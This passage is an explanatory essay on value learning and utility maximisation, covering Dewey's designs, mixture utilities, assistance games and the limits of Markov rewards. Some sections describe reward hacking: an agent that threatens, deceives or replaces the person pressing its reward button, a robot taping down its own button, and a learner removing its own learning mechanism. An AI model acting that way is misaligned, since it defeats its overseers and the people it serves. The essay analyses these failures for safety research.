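# Value learning and utility maximisation: when the two are equivalent and what the equivalence shows

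## Two ways to give an agent a goal

In value learning, an artificial agent works out from evidence what it should be trying to achieve. In the older approach, designers write the goal down in advance as a function that scores outcomes, and the agent takes whatever actions it expects to score highest. Such an agent is a *fixed-objective maximiser*. A *value learner* starts with several candidate goals and a probability for each, and revises those probabilities as it learns more about the world and, in most proposals, about people.

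LessWrong's reference entry *Value Learning* credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey was writing about machines far more capable than any that existed then. He started from the mathematician I. J. Good's conjecture that a very intelligent machine would repeatedly improve itself, and reasoned that the fate of human values would afterwards depend on the machine's goals.

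If the same agent can be described both as learning our values and as maximising an objective, designers can't judge its safety from either description. They have to look at how it learns and what it does with the result. The comparison matters to designers because people often present these as rival kinds of system and treat the learning kind as safer.

The machine that Stuart Russell proposes has a fixed objective, but it cannot pursue that objective without learning what people prefer. The principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* give the machine a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, and add that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) contrasts AI's "standard model", in which systems optimise a fixed and known objective, with a new model in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective.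 *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws a similar contrast when it describes his designs as systems that "defer to human correction rather than optimizing against a fixed target".

This raises three questions. Can an engineer rewrite every value learner as a fixed-objective maximiser? What does a successful rewriting prove about the agent? Which design mistakes does each description reveal?

### The basic terms

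Suppose a household robot makes Rosa's morning drink. It can ask her a question, brew tea or brew coffee, and after each action it receives an observation from its camera and microphone. A *history* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations up to some point. If the robot asks Rosa which drink she wants, hears "tea", brews tea and sees her drink it, those two actions and two observations are its complete history for that morning.

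A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after every possible history, or the probability of each action if the agent randomises. "Ask, then brew whatever she names" is nearly a policy, but the engineer must also specify what the robot does when Rosa doesn't answer.

A *reward function* scores steps or histories, and the agent tries to maximise the expected total. For example, the robot might earn one point whenever someone presses a button on its front. A *utility function* gives a single number to each complete history. Rosa's might give 1 to any history in which she gets the drink she prefers and 0 to any other, minus 0.1 if the robot bothered her with a question. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses a broader definition in which the utility function scores everything that happens in the world, including facts that the agent never observes,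 such as whether Rosa enjoyed the tea or drank it out of politeness.

A sum of rewards is already a utility function, since it assigns one number to each complete history. An engineer can also turn a utility function into rewards by giving zero reward until the last step, then a reward equal to the utility of the whole history. This works only if the reward function can depend on the whole history, and in ordinary reinforcement learning rewards typically depend on the current state alone. If rewards can depend on the whole history, then, as the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* notes, the choice between a reward function and a utility function makes no material difference.

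A policy's *expected utility* is the average utility of the histories it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. If tea and coffee are equally likely to be Rosa's favourite, brewing tea at once has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first and then obeying has an expected utility of 0.9, because she certainly gets the right drink and asking lowers the utility by 0.1. An engineer can double every utility, or add 7 to all of them, without changing which policy is best, because only comparisons between expected utilities matter.

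*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. Before breakfast the robot gives tea and coffee a probability of 0.5 each. Then its camera picks up a used teapot in the sink. Suppose the chance of a teapot in the sink is 0.8 if Rosa prefers tea and 0.2 if she prefers coffee. Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{tea}\mid\text{teapot})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

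Choosing the figures 0.8 and 0.2 is harder than the arithmetic. These figures make up an *observation model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what that person values. If Rosa's teapot is in the sink because her sister visited, the robot will apply Bayes's rule correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what Rosa values.

### The reward maximiser

Dewey's paper works through three designs. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 and that nobody can run, because it needs unlimited computing power. AIXI begins without knowing how its surroundings work or what earns reward. It treats every computable pattern of events and rewards as a hypothesis, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, and gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more probability. It then acts to maximise expected total reward, averaged over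 all of them. In symbols, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_m).$$

Here h is a complete history of m steps, P(h | π) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it follows π, and r₁ to r_m are the rewards it receives along the way. (Dewey's own formulas choose one action at a time, given the history so far. Scoring a whole policy expresses the same idea more briefly.)

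AIXI learns, and can even learn which actions bring reward. But it receives the reward as an input, like a thermometer reading, and it maximises the reading itself. Dewey objected that this goal does not match human goals, so very capable agents of this design would often work against the people who built them. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an AIXI that receives reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough AIXI need not further Bob's goals to get its reward, because it can threaten him, deceive him, or get someone else to take his place. Similarly, Rosa's robot could tape down its own button instead of heating the kettle.

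Early good behaviour offers little reassurance here. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) argues that a sufficiently intelligent system of this type behaves as intended only until it can gain decisive control over its reward channel. For example, a robot rewarded for making tea will make it well while it cannot reach its own reward button.

Dewey's objection, however, concerns an agent that computes the formula above. Engineers today train neural networks by reinforcement learning, and Levine points out that a network trained on some reward often does not seek that reward in use, especially when its new surroundings differ from those of its training. We therefore cannot work out from the formula whether a given trained system would tape down the button, and have to test it by experiment.

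### The maximiser of a fixed utility function

Dewey's next design drops the reward signal. The designers write a utility function U over complete histories, and the agent maximises

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,U(h).$$

The only change is that U(h) replaces the sum of rewards. Dewey called this an observation-utility maximiser, and he thought it better because the designers decide what counts, rather than whatever controls the reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two chess programs. A program that maximises reward would try to make its sensors report the highest reward, while a program that maximises utility would try to reach a winning position on the board. For Rosa's robot, the designers can write a U that gives points for the right drink and none for the button, so that the robot gains nothing by using the tape.

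How much this helps depends on what U measures. A designer could choose "the sum of the button presses" as U, which would make the agent a reward maximiser again. A subtler problem is that a history contains only the agent's own actions and observations. If U gives points for camera footage of Rosa drinking tea, a recording held up to the camera earns as many points as Rosa actually drinking tea. Heinisch mentions a version of this worry from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that distorts an agent's perceptions before they are used to calculate utility. The chess program avoids this problem because its utility function scores the actual state of the board. To get the same protection in a kitchen, a designer has to define the state of the kitchen.

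There may also be no best policy when histories have no last step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to utility functions over endless histories and proved that a best policy exists if the function is *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change the score only slightly. In their example of a function that isn't continuous, an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step always gives a little more, so no policy is best. A best policy does exist when the number of steps, actions and observations is finite, as it is for a robot making breakfast.

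The serious difficulty with this design is writing U. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares argues that the highest-scoring outcome is a world full of animatronic figures that mimic human joy, a criticism Hibbard later accepted. The recogniser in effect counts things that look happy, whether or not they matter morally. Forbidding animatronics would not help much, because the machine would find the next-best way to raise the same count.

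### The value learner

Nobody can write by hand a formal rule that picks out cats in a video, Soares observes, but engineers can train a program to recognise them. Value learning applies the same indirection to goals. In Dewey's version the designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions together with a *learning rule*, written P(U | h), which gives the probability that each candidate U is the right one in light of a history h. The agent then maximises

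$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

To evaluate this, we score each complete history under every candidate, weight each score by the probability that the learning rule gives that candidate after that history, and add the results. We then average these sums over histories, as before.

Dewey thought this was better than a fixed utility function because the designers no longer have to know the right U. Instead, they have to include it in the pool and specify what counts as evidence for it. This does make their task easier, though perhaps not by as much as it sounds, since the trouble in the example of Rosa's sister and her teapot came from specifying the evidence.

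The formula conditions the learning rule on the complete history, including the part that has not happened yet, rather than on what the agent knows today. *Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post about Dewey's paper, shows why with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The drone can find out which for a small penalty. If it judged that plan by its current, evenly split probabilities, it would see no benefit in it.

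The same thing happens in the kitchen if the pool contains U_tea and U_coffee. Each gives 1 if Rosa gets the drink in its name and subtracts 0.1 for a question, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Consider the history in which it asks, hears "tea" and brews tea. Scored with the starting probabilities, that history is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.4. Brewing tea without asking is worth 0.5, so a robot that calculated this way would never ask. Dewey's formula uses the probabilities that the learning rule gives after the history. Because the robot has heard "tea", U_tea then has a probability of 1, so the history is worth 0.9 and the robot asks.

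Other kinds of learner lack this feature. Soares considers a system that ranks outcomes by its present ratings and adjusts those ratings when it receives labelled examples. If it now rates animatronic happiness highly and can foresee that more examples would lower that rating, then further learning is a loss by its present ratings, and it may act to remove its own learning mechanism. Both systems learn what to value in the ordinary sense, but only Dewey's scores a plan by what the agent will have learned by the end of it.

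Even so, whether the formula works depends on its learning rule. Dewey held that under a well-behaved rule the agent cannot push the probabilities towards a candidate that is easier to satisfy, but a designer can easily write a badly behaved one. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* examines agents that learn the true utility function from a reward signal, and concludes that without a further constraint on their actions they are no less prone to tamper with the signal than a plain reward maximiser. If the robot's learning rule takes every button press as proof that the last drink was right, the robot again has a reason to use the tape.

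The inner sum in Dewey's last formula takes a complete history and returns a number, so it is itself a utility function over histories. The whole formula therefore has the same form as the one for a fixed utility function. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point: updating utility functions on the interaction history "just gives you back a utility function".

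## Rewriting a value learner as a maximiser of one utility function

The inner sum in Dewey's last formula is a utility function, so an engineer can compute it for every history before switching the agent on and use the results as a fixed objective.

### The procedure

The engineer begins by writing down the learning rule P(R | h), the probability of each reward function R given the history h. (R is the more common symbol for what Dewey wrote as U.) *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as only this set of probabilities, because anything people would call learning a reward function must at least be able to produce them. The online note *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* applies the same definition to question-and-answer sessions, observation of human behaviour and cooperative learning. Two programs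 that calculate differently count as the same learning rule if they assign the same probabilities after every history.

The engineer then averages the candidates' scores for each history, using the probabilities that the rule gives after that same history:

$$W(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h).$$

W is the *mixture utility*. If the tea candidate has probability 0.7 after a history that scores 1 under the tea candidate and 0 under the coffee candidate, W assigns that history a utility of 0.7. This average is meaningful only if the candidates share a scale.

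It remains to check that an agent maximising W makes the same choices. The value learner's expected value for a policy π is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,W(h).$$

The second step only renames the inner sum. Because the equality holds for every policy, the two descriptions rank all policies in the same order and have the same best policies.

The two descriptions also agree partway through a history. Suppose the robot has asked its question and heard the answer. The engineer replaces P(h | π) with the probability of each complete history given what has happened so far, and leaves W unchanged. The same one-line argument shows that both agents have the same best continuations. The proof requires that histories end and that the agent scores a plan by the probabilities it will hold at the end, not by those it holds now.

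An agent with a fixed W can still change its mind about what Rosa wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a program that learns by trial and error follows a single policy throughout, even though it responds differently to the same situation as it gains experience. This is possible because the action a policy selects depends on the whole history. Likewise, the number W assigns to each history never changes, but fewer histories remain possible as the morning goes on. The paper accordingly lists Dewey's value learning as one of several ways to choose a utility function over histories.

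### When there is nothing left to learn

Suppose the robot cannot ask questions and will see nothing that bears on Rosa's taste. The learning rule then gives each candidate the same probability after every history. Call these probabilities 0.6 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and the mixture utility becomes

$$W(h)=0.6\,R_{\text{tea}}(h)+0.4\,R_{\text{coffee}}(h).$$

Here the probabilities act exactly like fixed weights. One engineer might be sure that Rosa wants one drink and dislikes the other, and think there is a 60% chance that the one she wants is tea. Another might believe that she enjoys both, and values tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.4. The engineers believe different things about Rosa, but their robots behave identically.

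The candidate reward functions can also be replaced with others without changing what the agent does. Suppose an agent gives two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, a probability of 0.5 each. An agent that is certain of their average behaves in the same way. So does an agent that gives a probability of 0.5 each to 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, because the weighted sum is the same. This holds even though each of these last two candidates counts one of the original goals as something to avoid, and perhaps nobody believes either of them.

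Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a robot that first watches a person and then works alone. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person can make two items, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

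Suppose the person makes two staples, and the robot knows that she does this exactly when θ is below 1/3. The robot now considers every value between 0 and 1/3 equally likely, which gives an average of 1/6. It gets no more evidence, and the expected value of each option depends only on this average, so it should ignore its remaining uncertainty and act as if θ were exactly 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so it makes staples. If the person had made one of each, the average would have been 1/2, and fifty of each (worth 50) would have been better than ninety of either (worth 45).

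### Tea, coffee and one question

The robot can now ask Rosa which drink she wants. It assigns probability 0.6 to "Rosa wants tea" and 0.4 to "Rosa wants coffee". The scores are as before (1 for the right drink, 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 for a question), and Rosa always answers truthfully. The morning ends when the robot serves a drink, so there are six possible histories.

| Actions | Answer heard | Probability of tea after the history | Score if she wants tea | Score if she wants coffee | W |
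|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | none | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Serve coffee | none | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ask, serve tea | "tea" | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ask, serve coffee | "tea" | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Ask, serve tea | "coffee" | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask, serve coffee | "coffee" | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a second robot has only the last column as its objective. Its program contains nothing about what Rosa wants, but it does need to predict what it will hear, and it expects "tea" with a probability of 0.6. If it asks and then serves whatever she names, it gets 0.9 either way. Serving tea unasked gets 0.6, and serving coffee unasked gets 0.4. If it asks and then serves tea regardless, it gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.5. Asking and then serving coffee regardless gets 0.3, and asking and then serving the opposite gets −0.1. Those are all the policies that don't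 involve randomising, and the value learner gives each one the same value as the second robot does, so both robots ask.

The figure 0.6 was the value learner's probability that Rosa wants tea, but for the second robot it is the probability that a sound reaches the microphone. The proof above uses the same P(h | π) on both sides, so a robot with the right W but a bad forecast of Rosa's answers could still choose badly.

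In the third and fifth rows of the table, the robot takes the same actions and serves the same drink, yet W assigns 0.9 to one history and −0.1 to the other. The objective has to depend on the answer heard as well as on the drink served. Suppose an engineer ignored the answer and gave a score of *a* to "asked, then served tea" and *b* to "asked, then served coffee". The expected score of asking and then obeying would be 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of *a* and *b*, which the robot could get by ignoring the answer, so no choice of *a* and *b* gives the robot a reason to listen. An engineer who averages the candidates once, with the starting probabilities, makes this mistake and gets a robot that never asks, as in the earlier calculation.

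The rewriting saves the designers no work, because they still needed the two candidates, the starting probabilities and the assumption that Rosa tells the truth to fill in the last column. A more complicated morning, with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, would have 10⁴⁰ complete histories, too many to list in a table. In practice a program would calculate W when needed, by running the learning rule on the history and averaging the candidates' scores, which is what the value learner's program already did.

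Sometimes the mathematics does produce a shorter objective. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that will at some point be told its true reward function, and can learn nothing about it before then. At each step there is a fixed chance p that somebody tells it, whatever it has been doing. They prove that until that moment the agent can act optimally by maximising a single fixed reward for each state s of the world:

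$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\overline{R}(s)+p\,\overline{V}(s).$$

The first term contains the average of the candidate rewards in state s. The second contains the average, over the candidates, of the most that the agent could go on to earn from s once it knew which candidate was right. (The agent also has to discount future rewards more steeply, multiplying its usual discount factor by 1 − p.)

Suppose Rosa's robot is waiting for her to order a drink, which she does with probability p = 0.1 each minute. Waiting earns nothing in itself. If the robot waits beside the tea caddy, the rest of the morning will be worth 0.95 if she orders tea and 0.7 if she orders coffee, because it then has further to walk. If it waits beside the kettle, the rest will be worth 0.9 in either case. The averages are 0.85 and 0.9, so R′ is 0.085 at the caddy and 0.09 at the kettle. The robot should wait at the kettle, even though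 tea is more likely than coffee. If p falls to zero, R′ reduces to the average reward and the robot uses fixed weights again.

### Treating the unknown reward as a hidden fact

Another way to reach a fixed objective is to move the uncertainty out of the objective and into the world. Suppose the name of Rosa's favourite drink is on a card in a locked drawer, and the robot's objective is to serve the drink named on the card. That objective is fixed, but the robot doesn't know which drink to serve because it hasn't seen the card.

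Formally, the engineer adds the unknown preference θ to the description of the world, so the full state becomes a pair (s, θ), where s is everything the robot can see. The result is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state, so it keeps probabilities over the possible states and updates them as observations arrive. The reward function is known from the start, and only one of its inputs, θ, is hidden.

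This route leads to the same mixture utility. Write R_θ(h) for the score of history h when the preference is θ. Then

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\theta)\,R_\theta(h)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,R_\theta(h).$$

On the left, the engineer fixes what Rosa wants and then considers what might happen, while on the right the engineer fixes what happens and then considers what she probably wanted. Both sides multiply each score by the probability of that preference and that history occurring together, so they are equal. The inner sum on the right is W(h), with Bayes's rule as the learning rule. P(θ | h) does not depend on the robot's own policy, because the robot can react only to things already in the history, so its choices give no extra evidence about Rosa.

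The step can't always be reversed, because Dewey's formula also allows learning rules that don't track any hidden fact, such as one in which every button press counts as proof that the last drink was right.

The hidden-fact version is convenient for computation because existing methods for fixed rewards apply to it. Armstrong and colleagues used one in a small experiment with an agent that doesn't know whether its reward is for becoming a banker or a doctor. The agent had three possible states of belief (certain of one, certain of the other, or evenly split) and twelve possible positions on a grid. They trained it on the 36 combined states with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

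### Adding the person as a second player

So far Rosa has been part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person as a second decision-maker. In their model, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Only the human knows θ, but both know how likely each possible value of θ was at the start, and each sees what the other does. Later writers usually call this an *assistance game*.

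They wanted to avoid a fault in a simpler design, in which the robot infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own. A robot that watched Rosa in the morning would then try to get coffee for itself. In their model, as in Russell's later principles, the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human".

A second decision-maker makes the problem much harder. The robot's best inference from Rosa's behaviour depends on how she chooses it, and her best behaviour depends on what the robot will infer. General methods for teams whose members have different information need computation that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game is easier, because it reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker.

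The reduction introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each preference she might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot say which. The coordinator might tell the robot to prepare bread, and tell the human to prepare bread if she wants the sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. After seeing what the human did, the coordinator updates the probabilities of the two recipes and issues the next instruction.

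Because θ is the only private information in the game, the coordinator's problem has one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. Every pair of policies in the original game has a matching policy for the coordinator that earns the same expected total reward. There is therefore a best pair of policies in which both players' behaviour takes account of the past only through the current state of the world and the robot's probabilities for θ. (The human also uses her knowledge of θ, of course.)

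The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from. In the kitchen, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes there are 4² rules for the human and 4 actions for the robot, which makes 64 instructions, and with ten recipes there are over four million. Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through the human's rules. Once the robot's plan for responding to each of her actions is fixed, a program can calculate her best action for each recipe directly, which leaves only the robot's four actions to search.

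### What the reduction assumes about the human

The coordinator controls both players, but in a real kitchen nobody controls Rosa. Suppose she and the robot agree that she will say "coffee" when she wants tea and "tea" when she wants coffee. This code works as well as plain speech, so the coordinator's calculation gives both arrangements a value of 0.9. But if Rosa speaks plainly to a robot that expects the code, she gets the wrong drink every morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction assumes designers can program both players to follow an agreed policy, and call this "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that it may still help to train people to be better teachers.

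The reduction also assumes that the human knows θ, that θ doesn't change, and that she always acts optimally. The model doesn't describe Rosa, for example, if she doesn't know what she wants until she has smelled the coffee.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study how a human and an assistant can coordinate over repeated play when the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees for this setting, and measure the shortfall against the best pair of policies in hindsight.

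Most engineers take a simpler approach and model how the human behaves. If her policy is fixed and known, she becomes part of the environment again, and the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used this approach for an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals, and theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They trained the assistant against a model of human players and tested it on houses it had not seen. The simulated human needed about 200 building actions alone and 158 with the assistant, and together they finished more of the house. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the same problem built almost nothing. The two problems are equivalent in that they have the same best policies, but I take this failure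 as a warning that an algorithm may still not find them.

A fixed model also doesn't account for people behaving differently when they know someone is learning from them. In the office-supplies example, suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she just did what was best on her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected her to act this way would conclude that θ was below 0.5, estimate it at the average, 0.25, and make ninety staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach in this way, which breaks the robot's built-in assumption that they do what is best on their own turn.

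Malik and colleagues allow for both teaching and mistakes. The human need not act optimally, as long as the robot knows how her choices depend on the value of each option, which includes the value of what the robot will do next. In one common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's belief update after a human action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely that action was under each goal.

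Suppose Rosa sometimes misspeaks, with β = 2, and the robot serves whatever she names. Saying the right word is worth 1 more to her than saying the wrong one, so she says it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. When the robot hears "tea", its probability that she wants tea now rises from 0.6 to about 0.92, instead of to 1. The value W gives to the history in which the robot asks, hears "tea" and serves tea drops from 0.9 to about 0.82. Rosa's tastes and the penalty for asking a question have not changed, but the engineer has changed the assumption about how she speaks, so the maximiser has a different utility function.

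For an ideal agent, which calculates all these sums exactly, the value learner and the maximiser of W make the same choices and expect the same value from them. The maximiser has no separate learning rule that an engineer could inspect or correct, because the rule is now part of its objective. If the rule contains a mistake about Rosa, the agent pursues that mistake as part of its goal. The rule also cannot be recovered from W alone. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from W whether the agent can steer what it learns.

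## When no exact rewriting exists

The proof that a value learner and its mixture utility agree assumes four things about the agent: its histories end, its candidate goals are on a list, it can put a number on every outcome, and it scores plans by the probabilities it would hold at the end of the history. If any of these assumptions is false, the rewriting can fail, so an engineer should check all four before accepting it.

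### Which values score the future

Suppose Rosa's robot again gives tea a probability of 0.6 and coffee 0.4, but scores every plan by those present probabilities. When it serves a drink, however, it acts on whatever probabilities it holds at that time.

If this robot asks, it expects to hear "tea" with a probability of 0.6 and then to serve tea. By its present probabilities that history is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.5. With a probability of 0.4 it will hear "coffee" and serve coffee, which by its present probabilities is worth only 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3. Asking is therefore worth

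$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.3=0.42.$$

Serving tea at once is worth 0.6, so the robot doesn't ask.

Even without a penalty, asking would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the robot would still decline to ask. Under a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, evidence obtained without penalty can never lower a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that the theorem requires dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent will later carry out the plan it now thinks best. This robot will not do this, so its refusal to ask does not contradict the theorem.

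For the same reason, no single utility function describes the robot over the whole morning. Suppose Rosa's sister makes the robot ask. Before the answer comes, it rates "serve tea whatever she says" at 0.5 and "serve what she names" at 0.42. The two plans differ only if the answer is "coffee", so a utility function that matched this ranking would have to score (ask, "coffee", serve tea) above (ask, "coffee", serve coffee). Once the robot has heard "coffee", it prefers to serve coffee, so the function would have to score the same two outcomes the other way round. Two separate functions can describe the robot, one before the answer and one after.

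The conflict could show in what the robot does. It would give up as much as 0.08 to jam its own serving arm on "tea" before Rosa speaks. (A utility function could reproduce even this by awarding points for the jamming itself, but with that much freedom a utility function can fit any behaviour.)

There are two ways to make the robot consistent. It can score plans by the probabilities it will hold at the end, in which case it asks Rosa. Or it can keep using today's probabilities when it serves the drink, in which case it maximises a fixed weighted sum and has no reason to ask. Either way the robot has a single utility function, but Rosa's answer can affect its choice only in the first case.

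### Histories that never end

Armstrong's online essay *Utility versus Reward function* asks when an engineer can turn history-based rewards into a utility function and back.

If the agent knows how many steps it will take, Armstrong proves that the conversion works in both directions. To get a utility function from rewards, the engineer adds up the rewards. To go the other way, the engineer picks any reference policy π and pays the agent, at each step, the change in expected utility:

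$$r(h_t)=V_\pi(h_t)-V_\pi(h_{t-1}).$$

Here V_π(h) is the expected utility after history h if the agent follows π from then on. Suppose the reference policy is to obey Rosa if she has answered and to serve tea otherwise. The expected utility is 0.6 at the start and 0.9 once the robot has asked and heard an answer, so the robot receives 0.3 for asking and nothing more for obeying. Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate values and leaves the final utility minus a constant. The choice of π makes no difference, because no actions remain at the last step.

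When histories go on forever, the agent usually discounts rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. Armstrong proves that every bounded discounted reward function still has an equivalent bounded utility function. He proves the reverse for any utility function that "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning that very late events hardly affect the utility. Without that condition, the method of rewarding the agent for changes in expected utility can fail.

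In his counterexample the agent has two actions, a and b. Its utility is 1 if it always chooses a and 0 if it ever chooses b. The reference policy is to always choose b. The expected utility under that policy is 0 whatever has happened so far, so every reward is 0. A reward maximiser therefore has no reason to choose a, even though always choosing a would give a utility of 1.

A different reference policy, "always choose a", does better. With it, the agent loses one unit of expected utility when it first chooses b. The penalty at step t must therefore be 1/γᵗ, so that it equals one unit after discounting. If γ is 0.9, the penalty for first choosing b at step 100 is about 37,600, and it grows without limit as t increases. Armstrong notes that the reward function may be unbounded even when the utility function is bounded.

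No bounded reward function can match this utility function exactly. As t grows, the value of choosing b once at step t approaches the value of never choosing it under any bounded reward function, while the utility function keeps the same gap between them at every t. If b is "break the cup that Rosa's grandmother left her", the utility function expresses an ordinary wish, but an engineer whose software accepts only bounded rewards can't express it exactly.

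### Rewards that forget the past

Reinforcement learning usually uses a *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. The mixture utility for the tea-and-coffee morning does not have this form if the state leaves out Rosa's answer, because serving tea after asking her scored 0.9 or −0.1 depending on that answer.

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. Suppose Rosa wants a robot to serve her one tea and one coffee over the weekend, in either order, and the robot's state is just the day. Its total reward is the reward for Saturday's drink plus the reward for Sunday's. "Tea then coffee" and "coffee then tea" together collect the same four rewards as "tea twice" and "coffee twice". If the first two plans both earn the maximum, the last two must earn it as well, so no choice of rewards makes only the plans Rosa likes optimal.

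This is a kitchen version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Another example in the paper is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The paper considers three ways of stating a task (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions) and proves that each can express tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

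Such failures are common in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known finite environment or reports that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having a single one that works in both.

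*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for whether a set of policies can be the optimal set under a Markovian reward. The set passes if each state can be given a list of permitted actions so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to the lists. The weekend task fails because lists that permit tea and coffee on both days also permit tea twice. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" also fails if it must be the only optimal policy, because any list that permits all three moves also permits always playing rock.

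The usual remedy is to put more into the state. If Sunday's state records what Rosa drank on Saturday, the weekend task becomes easy to express with a reward. Engineers can also write goals in a different language, such as temporal logic, whose formulas describe how events should follow one another. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that temporal logic can express a policy ranking that Markov rewards cannot, much like the one in Rosa's weekend, but cannot express some rankings that Markov rewards can.

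### What a goal must satisfy

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward function can express if the designer may choose the kind of reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over lotteries between histories. Their starting point is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, by which such preferences match the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

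- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

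The four axioms are enough for a reward that may depend on the whole history, since the designer can pay the agent the change in utility at each step. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utilities, it requires that putting the same first step t in front of two histories A and B only rescales the difference between them:

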